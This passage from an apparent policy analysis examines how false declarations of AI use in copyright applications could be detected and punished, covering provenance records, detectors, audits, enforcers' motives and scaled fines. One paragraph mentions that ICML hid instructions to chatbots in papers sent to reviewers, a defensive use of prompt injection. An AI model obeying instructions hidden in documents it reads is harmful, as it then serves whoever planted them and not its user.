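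Detectors make errors, while the main weakness of records showing how a picture was made is that they are often missing. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the system is optional, and screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads remove the record. A picture without a record may be AI-made, or it may be a person's work that lost its record when sent through a messaging app. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that people will keep removing the records unless others treat their absence as suspicious, which would be fair only if human work carried them too. Until then, the records will help honest people support their declarations much more than they will help detect false ones.

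Young and colleagues recommend combining watermarks with signed records. A watermark can hold a reference number that survives a screenshot, and a checker can use that number to find a stored copy of the signed record. For text, however, signed records work only inside formats such as PDF and Office files, so a paragraph copied out of the file loses its record.

### Drafts, files and testimony

Karr and colleagues conclude that a detector score should be at most one input to a review that also considers drafts, revision histories, declared AI use and the author's explanation. This evidence is most useful for mixed work because it can show who did what. A layered image file might contain rough sketches of the deer but a forest that appeared in one step. In Allen's case, the unedited Midjourney image served the same purpose.

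Nobody appears to have measured how often people judge such evidence correctly, but they are known to judge poorly without it. When Isley and colleagues had admissions officers rate a set of AI-written and human essays, the officers rated an AI essay as more suspicious than a human one about 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The evidence also comes from the person under suspicion, who may have lost it, edited it or never had it. An illustrator who sketches on paper and throws the sketches away has no more to show than one who never sketched. Prompt logs held by an AI company are more independent of the suspect, but companies delete them, and a model running on the user's own computer leaves no such log.

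In an American lawsuit, the owner may also have to answer questions under oath, where lying is a crime. If she lies, her story has to match her files, her emails and the memories of anyone who worked with her. That makes lying hard for a studio with forty employees, but much less so for someone who works alone.

The closest thing to large-scale proof came from the conference ICML, which hid instructions to chatbots in the papers it sent to reviewers. ICML could do this because it supplied the document that reviewers fed to the chatbot, whereas a copyright office sees only the finished work.

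### Who has a reason to look

| Enforcer | Motive | Powers | Costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright registry | An accurate register, but no gain from catching a liar | Ask questions, refuse, narrow or cancel a registration | Staff time, spread over half a million applications |
| Defendant in a lawsuit | Avoiding damages | Demand files and sworn answers, attack the certificate | Its own lawyers and experts |
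| Regulator | Public duty and political pressure | Demand records, fine, order corrections | Few staff for a vast number of targets |
| Platform | Keeping its legal immunity and its audience | Scan every upload, label, hide or remove it | Little per item, while users bear most of the mistakes |

The U.S. Copyright Office relies on what applicants tell it and has no tradition of investigating, and each doubtful application delays the others.

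A defendant in an infringement suit has the best tools for exposing a false declaration, and the strongest motive if the sum at stake is large. Suppose an attempt to prove a declaration false costs $20,000 and succeeds 40% of the time. The defendant should try only if success would save more than $50,000, so nobody would test the illustrator's $10,000 picture. A suit happens only if somebody copies the work and the owner finds out and decides to sue, and many of these disputes settle privately. Court cases therefore examine a small group of valuable works whose owners are confident enough to sue, and reveal little about ordinary applicants. Rivals who aren't being sued have even less reason to pay for an investigation, although they can send the registry a tip.

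Platforms are the only enforcers that can check nearly all content. But they can't question anyone under oath, and their software relies on the type of evidence that is weakest for work combining human and AI contributions. China accepts this limit by letting platforms label content as "suspected" AI. Such a label is a reasonable way to inform viewers, but suspicion is not enough to justify taking away a right.

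### Punishing a lie about something undefined

American applicants must declare AI material that is "appreciable", or more than trivial. Suppose the illustrator drew the outlines of her trees, let AI colour them and then repainted half of the leaves. She could honestly think the AI's contribution was too small to declare, though a rival might reasonably think otherwise. Under section 411(b), a court must find that she knew her application was wrong, which is hard to do if experts would disagree about whether it was.

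A detector can't settle whether a declaration is false, because it measures traces of AI in the wording or pixels, while the legal threshold concerns creative contribution. Saha and colleagues conclude that a rule allowing AI only for polishing is infeasible to enforce. A total ban is easier to apply, since any proof of AI use proves a violation, though detectors will miss many people who only polished. It also punishes harmless uses. A duty to declare every use has the same advantage, and its side effect is milder because it only leads nearly everyone to declare something.

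The admissions programme's essay rule left little to interpret, yet most applicants still seem to have broken it. A clear rule makes it possible to punish a lie, but people have little to fear from it if nobody checks.

### Four remedies and what they would cost honest people

A form could ask separately whether AI generated text or images that remain in the work, translated it, rewrote it or only corrected it. A false "no" to a specific question is easier to prove and harder to excuse as confusion. If the extra questions took two minutes per application, American applicants would spend about 17,000 more hours a year on forms. Specific questions would also turn an honest mistake that a vague form would hide into a definite false statement, and nervous applicants may tick every box to be safe. The categories would need regular revision as drawing and writing programs build AI into ordinary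 tools.

An office that randomly audited 1% of applications would have to examine 5,000 a year. At four hours each, that would take about a dozen full-time staff. The audits would barely deter anyone, since with a 1% chance of discovery, deterring the illustrator would take a fine of $690,000. They would be useful for measuring how often applicants hide AI use. If 1,000 random audits showed that 20% of applicants had done so, the true share whose hidden AI use an audit can expose would very probably lie between 17.5% and 22.5%. Nobody has such a figure today. Honest applicants who were audited, at most one in a hundred of all applicants, would each spend a few hours searching for drafts.

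Audits deter more when a detector picks the targets. If the detector catches 90% of liars and an audit proves the lie in 70% of those cases, the chance of discovery is 63%, above the 56% needed to keep the illustrator honest under forfeiture. But 90% is optimistic for anything except text written entirely by a familiar model. The best system's detection rate on circulating images was 60%, which would lower the chance of discovery to 42%. Pangram's rate on the newest model's rewrites was 20%, which would lower it to 14%.

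Lawmakers could require creators to keep drafts, or AI companies to keep logs. Either would help most with work made partly with AI. China's six-month retention period for logs would rarely be long enough for copyright, where disputes can arise decades later. Longer storage, however, would leave companies holding years of people's private conversations. For creators, saving files is easy if the software does it but a burden if they work on paper or on several devices. A country that made copyright depend on such records could breach the Berne Convention's ban on formalities for foreign works. A milder version would let records count in the owner's favour without treating their absence as proof of anything.

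A fixed fine of $2,500 matters to the illustrator but hardly at all to a studio with a $1 million film. Fines could instead be scaled to the work's value. If admitting AI use costs an owner 70% of that value and a false declaration has a 42% chance of discovery, a fine of about two-thirds of the value, on top of forfeiture, would be enough to remove the financial gain from lying. That would be about $6,700 for the illustrator and $667,000 for the studio. Courts would have to estimate each work's value, probably from sales and licence fees, and owners would dispute the estimates.

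This remedy would punish some honest applicants by mistake. Suppose the office audits everyone its detector flags, and one in ten wrongly flagged applicants can't convince the auditor that they told the truth. If 1% of applicants hide AI use, about 500 honest applicants a year would lose their copyright and owe two-thirds of its value. Requiring auditors to have evidence of AI use besides the detector's result, such as a log, a file or a witness, would protect most of them, but more liars would go unpunished.
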